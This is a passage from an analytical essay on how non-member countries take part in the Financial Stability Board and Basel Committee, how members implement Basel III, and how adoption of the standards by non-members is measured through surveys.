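The European group met at the BIS on 5 and 6 November 2025 and discussed cyber risks, weaknesses in the financial system, the regulation of stablecoins and other crypto-assets, how ready authorities were to wind up a failing bank, and the FSB's priorities for 2026 (FSB, 2025). In June 2026 the group discussed advanced AI models. According to Finextra's *FSB Asia addresses cross-border payments, AI and climate change*, members of the Asian group met in Colombo and discussed the growing use of AI in finance, how to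 promote the FSB's crypto-asset rules across the region, and how they could contribute to the FSB's work on emerging economies.

Agendas like these show what the FSB and its guests discussed, but not how much the guests spoke. The dates are more informative. The European group discussed the 2026 work programme before the Plenary approved it in Riyadh on 18 and 19 November. But under the FSB's timetable, the secretariat sends out the final papers at least eight weekdays before a Plenary meeting, which in this case meant by 6 November, the second day of the European meeting. Members could still have raised the group's points in Riyadh, but it was rather late for the group to shape the draft unless the secretariat had also asked for its views earlier.

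### What a non-member can do in the Plenary

Suppose the Bank of Jamaica, whose deputy governor Jide Lewis co-chairs the Americas group, believes that a planned FSB recommendation would harm small island banking systems. It can raise the problem in the group, which can write a paper about it, but neither the bank nor the group can put the paper on the Plenary's agenda. Under the FSB's procedural guidelines, last updated in April 2021 (FSB, 2021), only members' representatives can propose an item, and the FSB's Chair decides whether to accept it. The bank would need Lisa Cook of the US Federal Reserve, the member co-chair, or one of the other four FSB members in the region to propose the paper.

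Lewis could attend the Plenary if the Chair invited him. The Chair can invite non-members to all or part of a meeting after consulting the members. Eric Helleiner, a political scientist at the University of Waterloo, wrote in *Global Financial Governance & Impact Report 2013* that the non-member co-chairs take part as observers. A co-chair who attends by invitation receives all the papers when the members do, so Lewis could read the draft recommendation and argue against it at the meeting.

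He could not block it, because the Plenary decides by consensus and only members count towards that consensus. Members can also have their minority views recorded in the meeting summary, which the FSB does not publish, but the guidelines do not give guests this right. Since one member's objection can hold up a text, Jamaica needs an ally among the members. Its region has five, while the Sub-Saharan African group has only South Africa.

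The other non-members in the group hear about the meeting afterwards. The secretariat shares a selection of Plenary documents with the RCGs within 14 days of the meeting, but any member can object to a document's release before the Plenary meets. Much of what the groups receive this way therefore reports decisions already made. If the Plenary decided to publish a draft for comment, the non-members can still suggest changes, as anyone else can.

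Non-members have a better chance of influencing a text in a working group, where officials are still choosing the options. The charter lets the FSB's committees include non-members in working groups, though under the guidelines the seats normally go to members. Since 2021, the standard form for setting up a working group has had a heading on whether and how non-members from the RCGs may take part. They can still be excluded, but the form must record that decision.

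### The Regional Engagement Chair

On 10 August 2026 Ayman Al-Sayari, the governor of the Saudi Central Bank, began a two-year term as the FSB's Regional Engagement Chair. He advises the FSB's Chair and Plenary on how best to use the regional groups to support the FSB's mandate. He was member co-chair of the Middle East and North Africa regional group from July 2023 to June 2025.

The FSB said that in some priority areas, such as crypto-assets, stablecoins and cross-border payments, it could make meaningful progress only with a good understanding of developments in non-member jurisdictions. For example, FTX, the crypto exchange that failed in 2022, had its headquarters in the Bahamas, which belongs to the Americas group but not to the FSB. Cross-border payments also often involve a non-member country. The FSB warned in October 2025 that the G20 would probably miss its end-2027 targets for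 making these payments faster and cheaper. In its work programme for the following year, the FSB (2026) planned "a particular push" for regional payment projects, to be developed with the regional groups.

The job description follows from these reasons why the FSB needs non-members. Al-Sayari has no mandate to represent the 69, and his appointment did not give any of them a seat or a vote. But as the governor of a member central bank, he can propose agenda items and object to decisions by right, which the non-member co-chairs cannot. If he took up the groups' requests, they would have a regular sponsor in the Plenary. The agendas of the next two years may show whether he does.

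### The Basel Committee's channels

The Basel Committee consults non-members mainly through the Basel Consultative Group (BCG), one of its four permanent groups. The BCG ranks equally with the group that leads the work on standards, and its stated purpose is to discuss new initiatives with non-member countries "early in the process". Like the FSB's groups, it has one co-chair from a member institution, the South African Reserve Bank, and one from outside the membership, the Group of International Finance Centre Supervisors, which represents offshore centres.

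The Basel Committee lists authorities from 47 countries in the BCG, 31 of which have no seat on the Committee. (The list still includes the banking supervisor that China replaced in 2023, so other entries may also be out of date.) Azerbaijan, Croatia, Georgia, Rwanda and Uzbekistan are in the BCG but in none of the FSB's regional groups. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates take part through the regulators of their special financial zones, so the BCG doesn't necessarily hear from the authority that supervises most of a country's banks.

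A further thirteen organisations belong to the BCG, among them the IMF, the World Bank and seven regional groups of supervisors or central banks. The regional groups matter most to countries that are not members themselves. Jamaica and Barbados are not in the BCG, but the Caribbean Group of Banking Supervisors is. A small supervisor may have no staff free to read a long draft on operational risk. Ten of them can share the work and send Basel a joint view, although the compromise is likely to be vaguer than any one of them would have liked.

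The Committee also has observers at its own meetings and in its working groups. Roughly every two years, supervisors from around the world meet at the International Conference of Banking Supervisors, which began in 1979. The Financial Stability Institute, a training and outreach body that the BIS and the Committee set up in the late 1990s, organises regional meetings where deputy governors and heads of supervision discuss the Committee's work. Because the institute exists chiefly to help supervisors apply standards, its meetings are better suited to explaining standards than to changing them, though complaints about an existing standard can influence its next revision.

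These channels differ in how early they give outsiders a say. An observer in a working group sees the options before anyone has written a draft. The BCG is supposed to hear of an initiative soon after that. A conference of several hundred people can do little more than approve or object. If Lall is right that large banks shaped Basel II by getting involved early, one observer place in a working group may be worth more to a non-member than any number of conferences.

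### The Core Principles, which outsiders helped to write

The Core Principles for effective banking supervision are the Basel Committee's minimum requirements for bank supervisors in every country. They include requirements on a supervisor's independence, its power to license and close banks, and its checks on how banks manage their risks. The IMF and the World Bank use them to grade national supervision, so even a country without a seat on the Committee can be judged against them.

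Non-members have helped write the principles from the start. When the Committee drafted the first version, published in 1997, its members worked with officials from Chile, China, the Czech Republic, Hong Kong, Mexico, Russia and Thailand. Nine more countries, including Brazil, India and Poland, were closely associated with the work. None of these sixteen was then a member. Ten joined in 2009, so part of this early consultation now looks like preparation for membership. The Committee revised the principles in 2006 and 2012, and the 2012 drafting group again included non-member supervisors from the BCG.

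The latest revision began in 2022. The Committee gave the work to a task force made up of its own members, supervisors from non-member countries, the IMF and the World Bank. The task force looked at what had changed in banking and supervision since 2012, including operational resilience (a bank's ability to keep working through a cyber attack or similar disruption), climate-related financial risks, digital finance and the growth of lending outside banks. The Committee published a draft on 6 July 2023 and took comments until 6 October. Supervisors from member and non-member countries endorsed the final text, which still has 29 principles, at their international conference in Basel in April 2024, and the Committee published it on 25 April.

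Non-members were involved in the Core Principles at every stage, from the first draft to the endorsement. They were much less involved in the crypto-asset standard, probably because the two texts serve different purposes. The Committee writes its capital standards for internationally active banks, most of which have their head offices in member countries, while the Core Principles are meant for all countries. If no one with experience supervising banks in a country like Ghana or Peru had helped write them, the principles would have been less useful there, and the IMF would have found it harder to justify applying them.

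Non-members were present, but their effect on the wording is harder to establish. Comparing the 2023 draft with the 2024 text and looking for requests from the comment letters would measure only the influence of the public stage. Any influence non-members had inside the task force would already be in the draft, and separating it from everyone else's contributions would require reading the task force's internal papers or talking to participants.

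### Whether non-members' views change anything

Before the regional groups existed, Helleiner (2010) listed legitimacy in the eyes of non-members among the serious challenges facing the new FSB. Three years later, when the groups were operating, Helleiner still considered most countries outsiders, affected by the FSB's deliberations "without having much say in them". The groups could send recommendations to the Plenary, but the Plenary did not have to answer them.

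Helleiner wanted the FSB to reply to the groups' recommendations, give the non-member co-chairs full membership of the Plenary, and explain how it chose whom to invite. He also wanted the groups to have secretariats in their own regions. In the long run he favoured opening the FSB to all countries, citing the argument of Paul Martin, then Canada's finance minister, that it is unreasonable to expect governments to follow rules "forced" on them by a process in which they took no part.

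Helleiner took up the two obvious objections to universal membership. The first is that a Plenary with 150 countries would be unmanageable, but the IMF deals with the same problem by having most countries share a seat with others. The second is that non-members might refuse the commitments that come with membership, and Helleiner answered that nobody could know until the FSB invited them. The FSB's 2010 plan offers a better reply to the second objection. Under the plan, countries in the regional groups would be "expected to implement international financial standards" and to undergo reviews by the IMF and the World Bank. The FSB was therefore already asking non-members for much of what it asks of members, without offering them a vote. However, an expectation is weaker than a commitment, and a large Plenary working by consensus would still give many more governments the power to hold up decisions.

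The FSB has responded in stages. In a report for the G20's Brisbane summit, the FSB (2014) proposed to strengthen the voice of emerging and developing economies by giving a second Plenary seat each to five existing members: Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. In 2018 it decided to review how well the regional groups worked. Officials from member and non-member authorities in all six groups carried out the review, led by a Canadian and a Botswanan central banker, and the FSB announced the results in early 2020.

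The FSB and the regional groups agreed to involve non-members earlier, through working groups, surveys and workshops. They also agreed to make it easier for the co-chairs to contribute to Plenary discussions, and to hold a forum for emerging and developing economies, which had last met in 2017, every year alongside a Plenary meeting. The reforms fell short of what Helleiner had asked for, because they gave non-members better access without changing who made the decisions. The FSB also did not adopt the idea that it should have to reply to the groups' recommendations. The 2021 guidelines provide for a published report on how the FSB has dealt with comments from the public, but contain nothing similar for recommendations from a regional group.

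This review is also the clearest documented case of non-members changing an FSB text. The FSB amended its procedural guidelines in April 2021 and recorded that it did so to include the new form for working groups agreed in the review. Every step from the non-members' work to the new wording is therefore on record. But the text is an internal rule about meetings, and it did not require any bank to change its practices.

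The groups have tried to influence financial rules, but their effect on those rules is much harder to trace. According to the FSB's *Archives*, the Asian group published a report in August 2014 on how the rules for the world's most important financial firms were affecting its region. Eight weeks later, the FSB published a draft on a problem that many host countries had.

Crisis management groups bring authorities together to plan how to wind up a global bank. Mondaq's *FSB consults on guidance on cooperation and information sharing* (2014) explains that they included only countries where the bank's operations mattered to winding up the whole group. For example, a bank with 1,000 in assets might hold 10 of them through a subsidiary in a country whose banks hold 40 in total. The subsidiary is only 1% of the bank, so its supervisor is not included, but it is a quarter of the country's banking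 system, so the bank's failure would cause a crisis there. The FSB's draft guidance covered how to identify such countries and what information the home authorities should share with them.

The guidance, which the FSB completed in 2015, is something a consultative group full of host countries would ask for, but the regional groups may not have been responsible for it. Eight weeks is a short time to produce a draft of this kind, which suggests that work on it began before the Asian report came out. Some of the FSB's own members are also mainly host countries for global banks and would have wanted the same guidance. Crediting the regional groups would require evidence of an earlier request from them, or an FSB paper naming them as the source.

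The FSB's *Overview of Progress in the Implementation of the G20 Recommendations*, written for the G20 in November 2014, reported that the relevant bodies had taken up some of emerging economies' concerns and were addressing them in later changes and guidance. Other concerns remained, including the effect of new derivatives rules on small markets and the shortage of staff to put the reforms into practice. The monitoring drew on discussions in the regional groups, so non-members' complaints did reach the G20 in writing. But the passage covers members such as Brazil and India as well as non-members, and does not link any change to a particular country or group.

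Non-members may have more influence than the public record shows, because FSB discussions are confidential and informal persuasion leaves no record. Non-members have helped to write a text meant for all countries and to redesign the FSB's procedures for dealing with them. No documented case shows them changing a capital rule, or any other rule written mainly for the members' own banks, against the members' wishes. Their bargaining position may be strongest on stablecoins and cross-border payments, where the FSB has admitted that it can't make much progress without them.

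## Getting members to apply what they agreed

Countries without a seat have good reason to ask whether members apply the standards themselves. The standards have no legal force, so the Basel Committee and the FSB rely on publicity. Members report their progress, officials from other countries review their rules, and the two bodies publish the results. Finance ministers from countries with poor records then have to meet with ministers whose countries did better.

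### The adoption table and the grades

The Basel Committee started its Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme in 2012. One half of the programme tracks when members adopt each standard. Members report whether they have published a draft rule, published a final rule or brought the rule into force. The Committee publishes their answers in a colour-coded table on its website and updates it about once a year. The table links to the national rules, so a member can't easily claim a rule that it doesn't have, but the colours don't show how strong a rule is.

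The other half deals with content. Assessors compare a member's rules with the Basel text, list the deviations and judge how much each matters. The Committee publishes a report with one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. Stricter rules earn no extra credit, so a country can't make up for a lenient rule on derivatives with a tough one on mortgages. A member may correct a deviation before the assessment ends, and several have. Prompting these corrections is probably the most useful thing the programme does, although the final grade reflects the corrected rule, so the member looks as if it had complied all along.

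A bad grade doesn't always get a member to change its rules. In December 2014 the Committee rated the European Union's capital rules materially non-compliant, partly because EU law exempted banks from holding capital against some of the risk on derivatives with most non-financial companies. The EU kept the exemption when it revised its capital law in 2024.

The assessments also run years behind the standards. The Committee took from 2012 to 2016 to assess all members' basic capital rules, and from 2018 to 2025 to assess their rules on stable funding and on large loans to a single borrower. In 2025 it began assessing the leverage ratio and the revised risk weights. It plans to publish reports on the EU and the United States in 2027 and 2029, and the last reports in the series in the second quarter of 2030, more than twelve years after it agreed most of the revised weights.

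The Committee also can't tell yet whether Basel III has narrowed the differences in how banks calculate their risk-weighted assets, because it can't repeat its earlier studies until members have fully implemented the new weights.

### Peer reviews and reports to the G20

The FSB examines most subjects less closely than the Basel Committee examines bank capital, and relies largely on peer reviews. A country review covers one jurisdiction, and a thematic review compares many jurisdictions on one subject. According to its *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*, the FSB monitors six areas most intensively: Basel III, the world's most important financial firms, bankers' pay, derivatives, the winding up of failing firms, and finance outside banks.

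A thematic review published on 9 October 2026 shows how blunt these reviews can be. The FSB's standard on winding up banks calls for a temporary public source of cash in the weeks after a large bank fails, because nervous depositors may keep withdrawing money even after shareholders and bondholders have absorbed the losses. Only four of 19 jurisdictions (the United States, Britain, Japan and Hong Kong) fully met the standard, and several were materially non-compliant, according to Caixin's *FSB评估全球银行危机处置机制 多地获“重大不合规”评级* (2026). In mainland China, two funds meant for such a crisis had not reached their target size, and the central bank had not finished the arrangements for lending to one of them. The EU also received a failing grade, according to Wood's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the FSB's secretary general.

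On other subjects the FSB has relied on members' own reports. By 2022 every member jurisdiction except China and Russia had reported giving its bank supervisors strong mandates, enough staff and enough powers. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, and the US Federal Reserve's own inquiry found that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough on problems they knew about. A member will seldom report that its supervisors are reluctant to use their powers. The FSB acknowledged in its *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) that it is hard to form a reliable view of the quality of supervision around the world.

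The results go to the G20, whose leaders endorsed the monitoring arrangements at Cannes in 2011 and have received a yearly progress report from the FSB since 2015. G20 communiqués mentioned Basel III 27 times between 2009 and 2024, more often than any other financial reform, to welcome progress and urge full and timely adoption. Some of the governments that signed these statements were themselves late in adopting Basel III.

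### The record on Basel III

The final part of Basel III consists of the revisions of December 2017 and new market risk rules of January 2019. It was due on 1 January 2023, a date the governors had set in March 2020 when they gave everyone an extra year because of the pandemic. At the end of September 2025, nearly three years after the deadline, the Basel Committee counted the rules in force as follows. (The right-hand column converts its percentages into numbers of members.)

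| Revised standard | Members with the rule in force | Out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, operational risk and the output floor | Around 80% | 21 or 22 |
| Credit valuation adjustment | Nearly 70% | 18 |
| Market risk | Nearly 40% | 10 |

Credit risk is the risk that borrowers don't repay. Operational risk covers losses from fraud, failed systems and lawsuits. The credit valuation adjustment covers losses on derivatives when the other party looks less likely to pay. Market risk covers losses on what a bank holds for trading.

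These figures are compatible with the finding that only about a third of members had applied every revised standard, because the 80% figure covers only the most widely adopted rules. A member that applies every standard must apply the market risk rules, and only ten of the 27 members had those in force, so the share can't be higher than nearly 40%. If nine members, or one third, had applied everything, just one of those ten would lack some other standard.

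The percentages also depend on how one counts the EU. Eight of the 27 members apply EU law, so a single decision in Brussels moves the total by 30 percentage points. More than 40% of members brought the final standards into force in the year to September 2025, and most of these were the eight EU countries, whose revised law took effect on 1 January 2025. The EU postponed its market risk rules, which explains most of the gap between 40% and 80%. If the EU counted as one member, ten of 20 jurisdictions, or half, would have market risk rules in force.

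Counting members also gives Luxembourg the same weight as the United States. When the FSB weighted members by their banks' assets, some of the gaps looked serious, because the United States and Britain were among the members that had not put the 2017 package into force. Several smaller markets were further behind on particular rules. Argentina and Australia had taken no step on market risk or the credit valuation adjustment. India had no date for operational risk and no draft for the standard method of measuring credit risk. Mexico had not published a draft of the output floor, and most of Türkiye's package was still in draft.

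Even a rule in force may not yet have its full effect. Once complete, the output floor will keep a bank's weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. The bank in the earlier example has weighted assets of 120 under the standard weights. Suppose its own models gave 70. The full floor would raise that to 87, and the bank's minimum capital from 5.6 to about 7. But the EU started its floor at 50% in 2025 and is raising it in steps until 2030. At 55%, the level for 2026, the floor for this bank is 66, which is below 70 and so has no effect. At 60%, from January 2027, the floor is 72, and the bank must use that instead of 70. The Committee's table has shown the EU's floor as in force since it started.

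Members did much better with the first part of Basel III, which the Committee published in 2010. Most of those requirements are now law across the FSB's membership, and the Committee's assessors have mostly given good grades, though many members finished well after the deadlines. The FSB credits the reforms already in place with helping to prevent a worse crisis in 2023. It expects Basel III to take nearly 20 years from its start to be fully applied.

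### The United States, the European Union and Britain

The United States has had the most trouble applying the final package. In July 2023 its banking regulators proposed a version that, by their own estimate, would have raised large banks' core capital requirements by 16% in total. The banks campaigned against it, and it never became a final rule. In October 2025 the FSB noted that the country had no new timetable. US regulators published new proposals on 19 March 2026, but these do not advance the country's status in the Committee's table, because it had already published a draft in 2023. American banks stay under the older rules until a final rule takes effect.

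The EU applied most of the package from January 2025, two years late. Besides the derivatives exemption, its departures from the Basel text include keeping a discount on the risk weights of loans to small and medium-sized firms, and giving banks easier terms for a few years on loans to companies without a credit rating. The European Commission put off the market risk rules first to January 2026 and then, in June 2025, to January 2027. It argued that EU banks would otherwise compete at a disadvantage while the American rules were unsettled.

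Britain chose January 2027 for the whole package. The Prudential Regulation Authority, its bank supervisor, had planned to start a year earlier but announced the delay in January 2025, saying it wanted to see what the United States would do. In July 2025 it proposed a further year's delay, until January 2028, for the part of the market risk rules that lets banks use their own models. On loans to small firms, Britain followed the Basel text more closely than the EU did. It dropped the discount from the minimum requirement to match Basel, but promised to reduce the extra capital it sets for each bank so that the total for these loans would not rise.

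Each of these delays made the next one easier to justify. Once the largest market held back, other members worried again about being stricter than their competitors and were no longer reassured by the promise that everyone would move together. In May 2025 the Committee's governing body unanimously reaffirmed that it expected full adoption as soon as possible, but the EU postponed its market risk rules again the following month.

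### The Quarles review

In 2025 South Africa, which then chaired the G20, asked the FSB to review how it monitors its members. The FSB gave the job to Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair and former Federal Reserve vice chair for supervision, and promised a final report on its monitoring tools in 2026. Four senior officials supported him, including Ayman Al-Sayari, the Saudi central bank governor, who has since become the FSB's Regional Engagement Chair.

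The interim report, published on 13 October 2025, used existing monitoring reports. Members had done best on the reforms agreed soon after the financial crisis. The derivatives reforms were largely complete, while the rules for winding up insurers and clearing houses, and most of the newer rules for investment funds, were not. Quarles wrote of a "concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years". He offered two possible explanations, fading memories of the crisis and the disruption of the pandemic, but left examining the reasons to later work.

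The United States had taken over the G20 chair by the time the FSB published the second report, *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review: 2026 report*, on 14 October 2026. The Bank of Japan announced it the next day in *金融安定理事会による「G20金融規制改革の実施モニタリングレビュー：2026年報告書」の公表について* (2026). The report examines how the FSB writes its own recommendations and whether this makes them hard to apply. The FSB has moved the examination of monitoring, the original purpose, to a third report, due in the first half of 2027, when Britain chairs the G20. A sceptic could point out that the change turned attention from the members' failings to the FSB's, at the request of the United States, the large member with the most left to implement. Still, the findings are specific enough to be useful.

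Quarles's group interviewed 18 current and former senior FSB officials, surveyed members of its standing committees, analysed its documents and compared its methods with those of other standard-setters, according to FinWave Japan's *FSB、G20金融改革の実施停滞を検証 勧告の策定手順や文書標準化など6分野で改善提言* (2026). The report attributes most of the differences between countries to their legal systems, market structures and political constraints. The FSB added to the problem by sometimes giving these constraints too little thought. Each working group largely made up its own procedure, so lessons from one set of recommendations often failed to reach the people writing the next.

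The wording of the documents also caused problems. Some gave a deadline for adoption, some gave only the date when monitoring would start, and some gave neither. In at least one case the FSB told members that they did not have to adopt a document and later used it as the benchmark in a peer review. A government could reasonably feel that it had been judged against a standard it never agreed to meet.

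The report recommends changes in six areas. The FSB would define what a "principle", a "recommendation" and "guidance" each require of members, and collect its recommendations in one place. It would write down a standard procedure, with exceptions for emergencies, and set a target date for each step from the start of work to the start of monitoring. Every new proposal would have to state the weakness it addresses and why existing rules are not enough. When a risk is new and poorly understood, the FSB would normally begin with broad principles and add detail later. It would consult its monitoring committee, in writing, on whether anybody could check compliance.

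The remaining recommendation is that, unless a matter is urgent, the FSB should consult the public and authorities in emerging and developing economies before it has a draft, and explain why it rejected important alternatives. This would make it easier for outsiders to tell what their comments achieved.

These proposals are sensible, but they can't do much for Basel III. The 2026 report covers the FSB's own recommendations and does not directly examine the Basel Committee's standards. Those standards are also already precise, with exact percentages and an exact deadline, which members missed. Clearer documents would help most with subjects such as investment funds, where the FSB leaves members so much freedom that it expects difficulty judging whether they have complied.

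### Failure or tailoring

This record may mean that rules without legal force work only while members remember why they wanted them. The timing supports this, since members adopted the 2010 standards when the crisis was recent and have been much slower with the 2017 ones. The only penalty for missing the deadline was a colour-coded mark in a table. The EU has had a poor grade on derivatives since 2014.

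Others think governments are doing what the system allows, and the FSB itself regards some divergence as harmless. The United States provides the best evidence for this view. A 2010 US law stops large banks from using their own models to lower their capital requirement below that of the standard method. The example bank would therefore have 120 of weighted assets, compared with 87 under the full Basel floor, although the American standard weights are older. The United States also sets a higher surcharge for its largest banks than the Basel minimum. An American bank may therefore hold more capital than Basel III would require, even though its government appears in the table as a laggard.

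Tailoring rules for domestic banks can cause problems even when it breaks no international commitment. In 2019 Quarles led changes at the Federal Reserve that relaxed the rules for mid-sized banks, including Silicon Valley Bank. Basel standards are meant for internationally active banks, so the United States was free to do this. The Federal Reserve's inquiry into the bank's failure later found that the changes were partly to blame, which Quarles disputed.

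One can test the two readings against each other by asking of each rule whether the national version is at least as strict as the Basel text. The American limit on models passes if one accepts the older weights. Britain's approach to small firms also passes, because the concession is outside the minimum. The EU's derivatives exemption fails, even if it is called tailoring. Lateness is harder to excuse than most departures in substance, because a country with no market risk rule in force has not tailored anything yet. But a binding treaty might not have made the members any faster. The same legislatures would have had to ratify it, and if Quarles's group is right that the main obstacles are national laws, markets and politics, some would probably have refused.

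## Measuring how far non-members have adopted the rules

Non-members never promised to apply the Basel standards, and the Basel Committee does not grade their rules as it does its members'. Most of the evidence about them comes from surveys in which supervisors described their own countries' rules. All 100 non-members in the largest recent survey, from 2018, reported having some version of the Basel capital rules.

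Such totals depend heavily on what the researchers counted as adoption. A country can adopt a rule on paper, by passing it or just by announcing that it will. It can adopt the standards in full, with every part in force. It can also apply them in practice, which requires supervisors who check banks' figures and act on what they find. The surveys cover laws well, but readers have to work out full adoption from the tables, and the surveys contain almost nothing about practice.

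### From Basel II to the 2015 survey

The Financial Stability Institute (FSI), the training body in Basel, surveyed supervisors about Basel II in 2004, 2006, 2008 and 2010. According to GlobalCapital's *Basel II Implementation ‘Widespread’, FSI Survey Finds*, 112 countries had implemented Basel II or were planning to by 2010, up from 106 in 2008. That total combines countries that had finished laws with those that had only plans, so the increase of six could consist entirely of new plans.

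According to the Financial Stability Institute's *FSI Survey* (2012), the FSI then limited its sample to jurisdictions outside both the Basel Committee and the EU, and adopted an approach similar to the one the Committee used for its own members. The 2010 total of 112 countries is therefore not comparable with later totals.

The most quoted figures come from the Financial Stability Institute's *FSI Survey* (2015). *Mind the Gap*, a Global Solutions Initiative policy brief on banking rules in developing countries, reports that 90 of 100 non-member jurisdictions were implementing, or preparing to implement, aspects of Basel II, and 81 aspects of Basel III. The survey covered 98 jurisdictions, but this discrepancy matters much less than the fact that the counts can include jurisdictions that were adopting only some of the rules or were still preparing to adopt any.

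The FSI asked each supervisor to report the status of every element of the rules as draft not published, draft published, final rule published, final rule in force, or not applicable. "Draft not published" included countries that had only announced general plans. Aruba chose it for three elements of Basel II and said it was unclear when it would publish a draft. Chile also chose it and gave 2017 as the expected year, but said the change needed a new law and nobody could tell when its congress would pass one. Vietnam had published a draft of Basel III's liquidity rule and marked everything else in Basel III as not applicable. On a literal reading of the brief, each of these countries was preparing some aspect of the standards.

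The FSI published the answers unedited. For 25 jurisdictions, it reused the 2014 answers because it had not heard of any changes. Some entries are inconsistent. Colombia reported that Basel II's standard method for credit risk had been in force since 2005, but also that its capital charges for credit risk followed Basel I. Other entries list rules that can't have come from Basel III. Uruguay dated its leverage ratio to 1990 and Zimbabwe to 2000, at least ten years before Basel III introduced one, though their rules may serve the same purpose.

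The status codes can also make a strict country look lax. Fiji had no draft and no date for Basel II's capital rules, but it had raised its minimum capital ratio for banks from 8% to 12%, which is above the Basel minimum. Belize marked all of Basel II as not applicable, explaining that the IMF had advised it in a 2011 review that it did not need Basel II because its banks did only traditional business. A count of adopters puts Belize behind other countries even though it followed expert advice.

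### The 2018 study

Hohl, Sison and colleagues (2018), in *The Basel framework in 100 jurisdictions*, avoided some of these problems. They surveyed 100 non-members in May 2018 and supplemented the answers with the countries' published laws and their own analysis. Unlike the FSI's earlier samples, theirs included EU countries that have no seat of their own on the Committee. Of the 33 European jurisdictions in the study, 23 follow EU law.

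The survey covered five requirements, including the risk-based capital ratio and the leverage ratio mentioned earlier. The large exposures rule limits how much a bank can lend to one borrower or a group of connected borrowers, normally to 25% of the bank's Tier 1 capital. The liquidity coverage ratio requires banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The net stable funding ratio requires banks to fund long-term loans with money that is unlikely to be withdrawn quickly.

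| Requirement | Basel III version | Older Basel version or own domestic rule | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based capital | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Large exposures | 14 | 77 | 9 |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | 54 | 27 | 19 |
| Leverage ratio | 16 | 4 | 80 |
| Net stable funding ratio | 15 | 1 | 84 |

All 100 jurisdictions in the sample had a capital rule, but 30 still used Basel I, which was then 30 years old. Another 10 used Basel II, and 60 used Basel III. Europe accounted for 31 of those 60. Among the 67 jurisdictions outside Europe, 29 used Basel III and 29 used Basel I. In the Americas, where the sample included many small Caribbean islands, 16 of 23 used Basel I.

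The leverage ratio is simple to calculate, so its low score is surprising. Part of the reason is that EU countries only required banks to report the ratio at the time. But the gap mattered in some countries. Forty of the Basel III countries let banks use their own models to measure at least one kind of risk. Only six of these had a leverage ratio, and 24, all in Europe, had an older type of floor under the models' results. The other ten had neither safeguard against a model that understated a bank's risks.

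The study also defined a Basel III country fairly generously. A country counted if it had Basel III's definition of capital, its minimum ratios, and rules for at least two of the three main risks (credit, market and operational). It did not need a liquidity rule or a leverage ratio. This is a sensible way to sort countries by their capital rules, but a reader who sees "60 countries under Basel III" could easily assume that they had adopted all of it.

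### What the figures on tailoring mean

Hohl and colleagues found that 97 of the 100 countries tailored the capital rules, a practice they call proportionality. They compared each country's rules with the version of the standard it had chosen and counted any change, whether looser or stricter. A Basel I country that added Basel II's charge for operational risk therefore counted as tailoring, even though it was requiring more of its banks.

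The figures for the other requirements include every country that wrote its own rule instead of using the Basel one.

| Requirement | Countries with some rule | Countries that tailored it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based capital | 100 | 97 |
| Large exposures | 91 | 51 |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | 81 | 44 |
| Leverage ratio | 20 | 13 |
| Net stable funding ratio | 16 | 6 |

Many changes made the rules lighter. Most of the Basel I countries required no capital for market risk, and 31 of the Basel III countries gave relief from that requirement to banks that trade very little. But 42 countries set a minimum capital ratio above the one in their chosen version of Basel (17 under Basel I, seven under Basel II and 18 under Basel III), and minimums in the Basel I group went as high as 15%. Several countries were lenient on one part of the capital rules and strict on another. The figure of 97 therefore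 mainly shows that hardly any countries copied the text exactly, not how far non-members have weakened the standards.

There seems to be no later count on this scale. The Basel Committee updates its adoption table only for its members, and the FSI's study is more than eight years old. The Committee had agreed the final part of Basel III just five months before the survey, too recently for the study to show how far non-members would adopt that part. Some of the 40 countries that were using Basel I or Basel II in 2018 have probably adopted later standards since, so the study's figures are more likely to understate formal adoption today than to overstate it.

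### One country, counted five ways

How far a country appears to have adopted Basel III can depend heavily on the measure used. A hypothetical country could have Basel III's definition of capital, minimum ratios, and charges for credit and operational risk in its law, but no liquidity rule, leverage ratio or limit on large exposures. Its supervisor might employ a few examiners, none of whom has learned to check whether a bank values its loans honestly.

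Suppose the example bank, with 12 of capital and 120 of weighted assets, operates there. It reports a capital ratio of 10%, but some companies have stopped repaying loans worth 4, which the bank still records at full value. A trained examiner would make the bank write them off, cutting its capital to 8 and its weighted assets to 116. The ratio would then be 6.9%, below the 8% minimum. The bank is breaking the law, although the report it filed with the supervisor shows that it complies.

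The bank also has a liquidity problem that nobody is checking for. Its 60 of government bonds are the only assets it can sell quickly. If a month of heavy withdrawals would drain 75 from it, its liquidity coverage ratio is 60 over 75, or 80%, below the 100% that Basel III requires.

| Question | The invented country | Non-members in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have any part of the Basel capital rules? | Yes | 100 of 100 |
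| Does it meet the study's definition of a Basel III country? | Yes | 60 of 100 |
| Does it have the Basel III version of all five requirements? | No | At most 11 of 100 |
| Does it have all five without any changes? | No | At most 1 of 100 |
| Does it enforce what it has? | No | No count |

The figures of 11 and 1 do not appear in the study, but they follow from its tables. Of the 60 Basel III countries, 51 had the liquidity coverage ratio, 14 the leverage ratio, 14 the net stable funding ratio and 11 the newest large exposures standard. At most 11 therefore had the complete set, and fewer if any of those 11 lacked another standard. Ten of the 11 had modified the large exposures standard, so at most one had the complete set as the Committee wrote it.

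The fourth test is too severe to be useful, because a country that set a higher capital minimum would fail it. The third test is fairer, but members don't do very well on a similar test either, since only about one in three had applied every revised standard by late 2025. Those standards are newer and harder than the ones in the 2018 study, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

Someone who wants to know whether the Basel Committee's ideas have spread beyond its members can reasonably use the first row of the table, which shows that they have spread almost everywhere. A foreign supervisor deciding whether to let the invented country's banks open branches needs the last row, and the surveys can't help with that. The large totals come from the first two rows, where the invented country gets the same score as a well-run one.

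### The crypto-asset review

The FSB's review of its crypto-asset rules is more recent and comes closer to measuring practice. In July 2023 the FSB published separate recommendations for crypto-asset markets and global stablecoins. A team of officials then reviewed how far countries had implemented them by August 2025. The Financial Stability Board's *Progress towards implementing comprehensive regulatory frameworks for crypto-asset activities* (2025) covers 37 jurisdictions, 13 of them non-members.

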